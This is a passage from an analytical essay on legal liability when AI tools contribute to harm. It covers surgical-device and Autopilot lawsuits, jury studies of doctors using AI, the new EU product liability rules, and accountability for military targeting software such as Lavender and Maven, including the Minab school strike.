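Under the learned intermediary rule, which applies in most American states, the manufacturer of a medical device can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The reasoning is that a doctor can understand technical risks, knows the patient and decides whether to use the device. The rule works less well when the doctor is new to the machine and someone else decides when beginners may operate.

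Intuitive argued that it had met its duty by warning Taylor's surgeon. The trial judge did not tell the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and the jury found for the company. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2015, relying on the learned intermediary rule (*Josette Taylor, Estate Of Fred E Taylor, Deceased V Intuitive Surgical Inc*, opinion by Judge Melnick).

The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict in February 2017. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Justice Owens (2017) held for the majority that the state's product liability act required Intuitive to warn the hospital, which bought the robot. The hospital chose which doctors could use the robot and needed to know its dangers to choose properly. The court also held that strict liability applied to these warnings, so Taylor's side had to show that the warnings were inadequate but not that Intuitive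 had been careless. The patient's side must still prove that the inadequate warning caused the harm, for example by showing that the hospital, if warned, would have required more supervised operations first.

Lawyers who defend manufacturers have tried to limit the ruling. Med Device Online (2017) describes the facts as unique, and Morrison Foerster calls the case an outlier that other states are unlikely to follow. They may be right about other states, because the ruling depends on the wording of a Washington statute. But the reasoning fits AI tools well, because a hospital may decide which staff use a program, how many cases they must read in an hour and when to install an update, and a warning that reaches only the doctor won't change those decisions.

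### How market authorisation can block a claim

Federal law can end a patient's claim against a device manufacturer before a jury hears it. Since 1976 Congress has barred states from adding to or departing from federal safety requirements for medical devices. The US Supreme Court treats an award of damages under state law as a state requirement, so the patient's rights depend on how the device reached the market.

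The riskiest devices need premarket approval, in which the FDA examines evidence that the particular device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims because the catheter had this approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, for instance by building the device differently from the approved design. They have to find the breach first, and the company usually holds the evidence.

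Most other devices, including the da Vinci and the TruDi sinus navigation system, reach the market through 510(k) clearance, the comparison with an existing product described earlier. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this clearance generally leaves state claims open, because the FDA has compared the device with another one instead of setting safety requirements for it. It has not decided whether state claims also remain open under De Novo, a third process for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

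Patients therefore have the fewest claims over the devices that the FDA has examined most closely. One argument for this is that a jury sees only the injured patient and should not overrule experts who weighed the benefits to everyone else. But a robot that cut tissue by itself might have no equivalent on the market and therefore need premarket approval. Federal law would then protect its manufacturer from most claims, while patients could still sue the supervising surgeon. This is close to a legal version of Elish's moral crumple zone.

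### The TruDi suits

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, the two stroke patients who have sued over TruDi, both had their operations in Texas. According to the AI Incident Database's *Donna Fernihough* entry, Fernihough had her operation on 19 May 2023 and claims that TruDi's AI-assisted navigation contributed to unsafe guidance. Ralph alleges in her suit, according to Reuters, that TruDi's supplier Acclarent rushed the software to market and accepted 80% accuracy as a target for some of the new technology.

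These are allegations, which Acclarent and Integra dispute, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the AI caused either stroke.

Neither woman could win just by proving that the software was inaccurate in general. Even if it identified a structure correctly in only 80% of cases, a patient would still need to show that it failed in her operation, that the surgeon acted on the error and that a safer design or better warning would have prevented the injury. Acclarent could answer that an ordinary surgical error damaged the artery or that the surgeon ignored other signs of danger. Both sides would want the logs and recordings to support their case.

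### A jury that divided the fault

A claim over a car crash has gone further through the courts than any of the AI surgery claims described here. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driving automation on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

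Benavides's family and Angulo settled separately with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. Tesla blamed McGee, who had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible.

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of compensation, so the victims could not collect the remaining $86 million or so from Tesla, even if McGee paid little of it.

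The verdict treats a driver's over-reliance as something a manufacturer can help cause. In the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The Miami jury could give McGee most of the blame and still hold Tesla liable for its share. In principle, a jury could divide fault between a surgeon and a navigation system's manufacturer in the same way.

The case also shows how much can depend on device logs. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find important data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. A patient's lawyer would find it harder to recover such data from a surgical robot, because the hospital owns the robot and will probably have kept using it.

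Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not cut them if it were based on the full $129 million.

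The award is not yet final. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, have also asked for a reversal, in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence for its findings. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict.

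### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few juries have decided whether a doctor was right to follow or reject an AI's advice, so researchers have put invented cases to members of the public. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that AI had also missed the problem, and others that AI had flagged it but the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in a duty of care.

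| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Participants blamed the radiologist about as much when the AI made the same mistake, as the small differences from the first row could be due to chance. They judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI was right. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the blame, at least for the brain bleed, presumably because ignoring an unreliable alarm seems more reasonable. A hospital that measures its software's false alarms would therefore have evidence to show a jury.

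These judgements could push radiologists to act on every flag. Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and four of them show a bleed. If the radiologist rejects all the flags and all four patients sue, the brain-bleed figures suggest that about three of the four would persuade a typical participant. If the radiologist orders another scan for all 100, 96 patients have an unnecessary test, but hardly anyone sues over that. When another scan is cheap and safe, this pressure may save lives. It is more dangerous when acting on the AI's advice means surgery or a toxic drug.

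In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which AI advised a doctor on the dose of a cancer drug and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Doctors who want to avoid liability would therefore have reason to follow AI advice that matches standard practice, but could not count on standard practice to protect them if they reject the AI's advice.

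In both experiments, people answered alone after reading a short description. A real jury hears experts argue and then deliberates, which could change the size of these effects or remove them. The results still matter if insurers and hospital lawyers believe them, because they advise doctors long before any case goes to a jury. How strongly doctors would respond to that advice is uncertain. In the simulation described earlier, telling doctors that they alone were responsible barely changed their diagnostic accuracy.

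### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written before software ran most medical devices. As before, patients must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product even when a company supplies it over the internet.

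It also makes claims easier to prove. Suppose a German patient suffers a stroke in 2028 after an operation with a navigation program that went on sale in 2027. The patient must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a scan showing damage well away from where a saved screenshot placed the instrument. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.

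A court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove the case even with the logs. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), the patient must face excessive difficulties despite the disclosure and show that the defect or the link is likely. Courts may also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

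Hospitals often hold part of the evidence, and a late change to Germany's new Product Liability Act addresses this by letting courts also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and regulators (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). Third parties can refuse to protect trade secrets, but their refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer.

The directive leaves manufacturers much less room to plead that their software changed after delivery, as Matthias imagined one doing in the argument for a responsibility gap. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), manufacturers cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that the rule covers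 defects an AI system learns while the manufacturer still controls it.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company might try this defence when a neural network fails on one rare kind of anatomy. The defence should fail if a feasible test on more varied patients would have exposed the error, even if the company never found it, because the standard is what anyone could have discovered. Member states may drop the defence, and Finland plans to continue without it.

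The directive applies only to products put on the market or into service from 9 December. In *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), DLA Piper expects the old and new rules to run side by side for about ten years. Most patients who have robotic surgery in 2027 will probably be treated with a robot that the hospital bought before the new rules applied, though Jones Day notes in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under them.

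Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and most were late. The table uses a late-summer count from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with Germany and Austria updated to reflect later news.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law published | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
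| Early steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some states in the second row may have finished since. The Dutch and Slovak bills were already in parliament, and Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) said on 30 November that the new Dutch rules were expected on 9 December. Eversheds Sutherland does not count Lithuania as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number of the act that the Lithuanian parliament passed in June. Austria's bill was still out for consultation in early November, according to Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline.

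If a state is late in writing a directive into national law, patients there usually cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The state's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and patients may be able to claim against the state for losses that the delay caused. Such a claim could require a second lawsuit from someone who already found the first one hard to afford.

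The directive also helps only with claims over products. A patient who blames a surgeon or hospital for trusting software too much must rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. European law has therefore changed more for claims over defective machines than for claims over people's over-reliance on them.

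The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm from over-reliance. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, because general warnings rarely helped people tell good advice from bad in the experiments on remedies. The power to disregard or stop the system is more useful, provided the hospital gives staff enough time to use it.

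Article 14 of the AI Act gives patients no right to compensation, but it could still help them in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume a defect if a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. A patient might argue that a program breached Article 14 by giving its users no practical way to question its output. Patients cannot make this argument yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

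Britain has not adopted the new directive. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI as products too, but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027. Northern Ireland must follow the EU rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, and Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

### What victims receive in practice

Most injured patients never make a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that only about 1.5% of injuries from negligence led to a claim. The figure predates surgical robots, but patients hurt by software may also not sue because nobody told them that software was involved.

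Cost rules out many of the remaining claims. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the winnings, often about a third, and pay the experts' bills in advance. Suppose a claim worth $200,000 has a 40% chance of success and the lawyer takes 35%. The expected fee is $28,000, so a lawyer who would have to spend $100,000 on surgeons and software engineers will turn the case down. At the same odds, a claim worth $3 million has an expected fee of $420,000. Someone with a permanent disability may therefore find a lawyer when someone who lost three months' wages cannot. Many states make this worse by capping damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases.

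Claims that do go ahead are slow. Studdert and colleagues (2006) examined 1,452 closed American malpractice claims and found an average of five years between injury and resolution. Lawyers, experts and courts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation, assuming the patient's own lawyer took a standard 35%. The system sorted claims moderately well, paying 73% of patients whose injury came from an error and 28% of those whose claims involved no error. Product claims against large companies can take even longer. Taylor's case was heading back for a new trial more than eight years after the operation, and the Benavides family is still waiting after seven and a half years.

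Settling is faster and safer for both sides. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, on undisclosed terms. Intuitive told investors in 2014 that it had set aside about $67 million for claims from patients. Plaintiffs can win much more at trial, but only if they can bear the risk of losing. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Miami trial. The verdict was four times as large, but the plaintiffs will get nothing from it if Tesla wins its appeal outright.

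Settlements also hide information that other patients could use. Sage and colleagues (2015) studied 124 malpractice settlements at a large university health system in Texas, and 110 of them included a nondisclosure clause. All 110 kept the amount secret, nearly half barred the patient from discussing the facts of the claim, and about a quarter barred reports to regulators. If a device caused the injury, a ban on reporting to regulators could keep the fault out of the database they use to look for such problems. The next patient's lawyer would then have to pay experts to find the same fault again.

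According to DLA Piper, state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France pay patients' claims and then seek to recover the money from manufacturers. Patients therefore don't have to wait for any dispute over the software to end, and the public body may have seen other injuries from the same device.

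## Targeting software in recent wars, and who answers for wrongful deaths

Unlike most injured patients, the family of a civilian killed by mistake in a war can seldom work out whom to sue or ask a court for the records, because armies keep most of the evidence secret and the law shields them from most claims. Public knowledge of targeting software in Gaza and Iran comes mainly from official statements and from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously, with very little from published documents.

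### From raw data to a recommended target

A decision-support system for targeting takes in more data than any staff could review, including drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files. It matches items that concern the same person or place, so that a radar signal and a building in a photograph become one entry on a map. It then labels or scores each entry, for example as a probable missile battery, and ranks the entries by what the commander wants to attack. Some systems also propose a weapon and a unit to fire it.

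Errors can enter at any of these steps. The software may link a phone to the wrong person or mistake a tractor for a launcher. It may also correctly copy a years-old label that is no longer true. Better image recognition won't fix an outdated label unless the software compares the label with a recent image.

People review the result before anyone fires. In American practice, these reviewers have traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

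A long chain of reviewers protects civilians only if the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose each of four reviewers misses a wrong label one time in five. If their evidence is independent, all four will miss it about once in 625 cases. But if all four rely only on the same wrong database entry, they will all miss the error every time.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two targeting software systems in Gaza. One, Gospel, recommends places to attack. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts who combine drone footage, intercepted communications and records of how people move. Press reports and Israeli military sources claim that Gospel uses these data to locate militants far faster than analysts could.

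Lavender marks people as potential targets. Almost everything known about it comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. They said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with known militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the list of potential targets held up to 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. Fortune could not verify this.

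The 90% almost certainly means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, so a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. Suppose it meant instead that Lavender classified 90% of militants and 90% of civilians correctly. If Lavender scored 2 million people, of whom 30,000 were militants, it would have marked 27,000 militants and 197,000 civilians, about six times as many people as the reported list contained.

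Abraham reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the system had chosen each name or to examine the raw intelligence (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source told him that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. An officer told The Guardian that he checked dozens of targets a day in this way.

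Israel's military disputes this. A spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) described Lavender as a database to help analysts, who must make an independent assessment under army directives. An intelligence officer and a field commander must then approve each target in a separate process. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army also denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan support the army's account, calling tools like Lavender and Gospel "a very preliminary" part of a process in which legal advisers and senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room".

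The army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did, so their accounts are partly about different things. They conflict more directly on whether a careful review followed the 20-second check. If Mimran and Dahan are right, the check was a first screening, but Abraham's source said it came just before authorisation. The army may also have kept its fuller review for buildings and senior commanders and approved low-ranking suspects quickly. RUSI considers the facts contentious and doubts that outsiders can fully judge them without access to the systems.

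Even if accurate, the officers' testimony is weak evidence of automation bias. By their account, commanders had already decided how far to trust Lavender, and officers who approved names quickly were following that policy. Checking 60 names a day at 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so the number of names doesn't explain the short checks unless the officers had much other work. The check was also too narrow to catch most errors. It could remove a woman marked by mistake, but a civilian man would pass however attentive the officer was.

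### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have said more on the record about the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a public talk in March in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems with a single display. A commander can use it to identify a target, see which unit is best placed to strike, and choose among proposed attacks by clicking. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in a briefing that AI tools were helping his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds.

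The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Klare writes that Maven has used Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024 and can now rank targets by type and importance, then produce a new list after processing damage reports. The government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

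American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, about 340 a day, according to the White House. They hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Reviewers working at the old pace would soon fall behind, though these figures don't show how long anyone spent checking a target.

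### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, and the site gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

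In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) of a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the school strike and had used outdated data. People briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established who should have verified the data. Officials also said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026) reached the same view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former officials and unnamed sources who said the site probably came from a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the site again a day or two before the strike, and if they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. By this account, more use of AI might have saved the school.

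In July, three anonymous sources told CNN that before the US strike that hit an Iranian school, the Pentagon's databases had carried warnings that some Iranian records were years out of date, and that senior commanders had approved targets anyway to save time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites until later. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the old intelligence to two databases, one of them a newer AI-powered platform meant to replace the other.

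In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

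| Account | Kind of evidence | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in The New York Times, March | Anonymous testimony | New technology unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, March | Interviews with former officials and anonymous sources | Human analysts missed the change, and AI might have caught it |
| CNN, as reported by Aydogan, July | Anonymous testimony | Correct warnings that commanders set aside |
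| Investigators in the Los Angeles Times, September | Anonymous testimony | Staff expected Maven to flag old data |
| Palantir, September | Company statement | No evidence of fault |

CNN and Bloomberg describe opposite errors. A commander who sets aside a correct warning relies on the software too little, while staff who don't look because they assume the software would have warned them make an omission error. Both could have happened in the same case. Commanders may have waived the warnings in the databases, and people who later saw the target in Maven without a warning may have assumed that somebody had checked the target. Investigators could test this by checking whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings.

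The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If most fixed sites carried the same alert, a commander could not have learned from it which of them had become a school. The commander could have learned this from the analyst's 2019 note, but it never reached the people who built the strike list.

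No published official document shows that AI played a part in the deaths, and in no account cited here did software choose the school by misreading an image. The best-supported explanation is that people failed to correct an old label. The reported over-reliance on Maven is plausible because the reports come from people inside the investigation, but they remain anonymous and gave few details. According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. If so, the staff had expected Maven to do something feasible that nobody had yet built.

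Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The team did not review the site in Minab. The review was optional, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

### Options that commanders never see

Software can also lead to needless deaths even when the commander is properly sceptical of it. In *The Triage Trap*, described earlier, the commander was right to reject the highlighted building but never considered the one beside it, which a different display might have shown.

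Suppose military planners could disable a radar site in 20 ways, and their software displays only the three fastest. The least harmful of the three would kill four bystanders. The eleventh fastest, an attack at night when nearby workshops are empty, would kill nobody. A commander who carefully compares the three displayed options and picks the least harmful has shown no automation bias, but four people die unnecessarily because the software did not display the night attack.

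Human staffs also narrow the choice, and they may do it worse when they are tired or share their commander's habits. Software could widen it by finding an approach that no officer had thought of. Its effect depends on how it ranks options and whether anybody can see the ones it leaves out. If it ranks them by speed and military value, it will tend to leave out slower, safer attacks. The Pentagon's civilian harm teams were responsible for developing lower-risk options, so cutting the teams removed people who might have noticed when such options were missing.

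An army could test for this by giving two groups of officers the same problem, showing one group the software's short list and the other the full set. It could then compare the expected civilian harm of the attacks each group chooses.

### Too many lawful targets

Shereshevsky regards the growing supply of targets as a deeper risk than automation bias. In an article with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, he argues that the law of war has always depended partly on restraint that it does not require. Soldiers may attack any lawful military target, but they need not attack them all. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike so many targets.

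Software can remove the last of these limits. In Shereshevsky's example, an AI system that generates 50 targets a day would produce 18,250 a year instead of 100. If every strike were lawful and killed one bystander on average, deaths would rise from 100 to 18,250. The increase would break no law, because the rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage one attack at a time. If the software also halved the average deaths per strike, about 9,100 bystanders would still die.

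Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. An army also needs aircraft, munitions and a reason to keep fighting, so a longer list of targets may not produce proportionally more strikes. In a bitter war over a city, an army without the software might destroy as much by choosing targets more crudely. Nobody has yet measured which of these effects is larger. The argument is still a reason to think that a more accurate machine might not reduce the number of deaths, even though it would reduce the harm from automation bias.

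Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter limits for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume that a strike is unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow harm to civilians only when the target is especially valuable. States would have to agree on what counts as valuable. A fixed limit could also encourage the defending side to place more soldiers among civilians, which is already unlawful.

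### Who can answer for an honest mistake

Suppose an officer reads on a screen that a building is a naval headquarters, honestly believes it and recommends a strike, but the building is a school. Each way of holding someone responsible requires something that this officer may not have done.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no soldier committed a crime. It must attack only military targets, and before attacking it must do everything feasible to verify what a target is. Just Security explains that an attack on a building that is in fact civilian breaks the first rule on its face, but that the United States considers the rule met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the building was a military target. On the American view, the state is therefore not responsible for an officer's mistake if the mistake was reasonable and feasible checks would not have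 revealed it.

How much an attacker can feasibly check depends on the time and staff available. In Minab the target was a fixed building, satellite images showed the change, and the United States chose when the war would begin. If 600 targets had out-of-date records and each took an analyst two hours to check, 50 analysts could have finished in three eight-hour days. The real numbers are secret, but the calculation suggests why an attacker that sets its own deadline cannot easily claim it lacked time.

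Criminal responsibility requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. An officer who believed that the school was a headquarters did not intend to attack a school, and carelessness is not enough. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, which makes a prosecution there even less likely.

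A UN fact-finding mission nevertheless concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also reported that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the leaked accounts of an old database label did not mention. The US State Department gave the findings no credibility. They are not legally binding, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes.

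Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, while the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. CNN's report makes recklessness easier to argue, because a commander who waived a warning knew that the record might be wrong. But a warning that a record is old is much weaker evidence of guilt than a warning that the building is a school. The case would depend heavily on whether the commander saw an alert about this particular site or approved a long list after hearing that some of it was out of date.

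Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit, if they fail to prevent or punish them. Just Security doubts that this applies to Minab because nobody appears to have told commanders that the school was misclassified. But it uses the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, that they consciously disregarded clear information. Military commanders can be guilty if they should have known about the crimes. Both tests still require a subordinate to have committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and the officer did not commit one if he or she made an honest mistake.

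American military law offers an easier route, because Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty even when it is merely negligent. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. The honest officer would not be liable if checking the label was somebody else's job, or if standing procedure was to trust the database. In Minab, the analyst who noticed the change recorded it, and the people who used Maven may have thought that others had verified the site. Article 92 also covers only people in uniform, so prosecutors cannot use it against a contractor or a civilian analyst.

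The remaining option is an internal investigation, which states must carry out when there are credible allegations of serious violations. American rules also require it. Internal investigators can find out more than any outsider, but the organisation under suspicion decides what to publish and whom to discipline. The Pentagon admitted within three weeks that its August 2021 drone strike in Kabul had mistakenly killed ten civilians, but it did not punish anyone.

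By autumn, the Minab report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while an official said the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon is not known to have released it since. A provision in the House defence bill would make the Pentagon give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. Unless Congress also sets a deadline for completing it, the Pentagon could delay by keeping the investigation open.

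### What families can recover

In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. Relatives of people killed on the flight sued the US government. They also sued the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system, alleging that its design was defective. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

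The US government can be sued only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has allowed many negligence claims but not those that arise from combat in time of war. The court held that this exclusion applied even without a declared war, and whether the ship had fired deliberately or by mistake. In the court's view, forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they use force against. The court also barred the families' claims against the manufacturers, because allowing them would have indirectly created the duty that Congress had excluded.

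*Koohi* would be a serious obstacle for families from Minab, including in any claim against Palantir. The ruling protected the makers of Aegis even though the families in that case alleged a defect in the machine itself. A patient injured by a faulty surgical robot does not have to overcome this rule, so people harmed by defective software have much weaker rights if an army was using the software to fight.

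The Vincennes families received money because Iran took up their case, suing the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the deaths. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The terms were $300,000 for each person who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, such as a schoolchild. These amounts imply 164 wage earners and 84 others.

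Iran would find it harder to repeat this. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. Iran had relied on treaties about civil aviation, which do not cover a school, and on a 1955 treaty of friendship that the United States has since ended. Without such a treaty, Iran would need American consent.

The remaining possibility is a condolence payment, which an army makes at its own discretion and without accepting fault. Congress's defence act for 2020 authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on these payments worldwide. Divided among 150 deaths, the full annual amount would come to $20,000 each, less than a seventh of the lower Vincennes rate before inflation. As enacted, the law also required a commander to find that the recipient was friendly to the United States, which would be hard for a family in Iran to satisfy. The United States had still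 not accepted responsibility for the strike when the UN mission reported in September, so an early payment is unlikely.

### Rules for weapons and rules for software

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, would not have prevented the reported misuse of Maven. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that a person has selected. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

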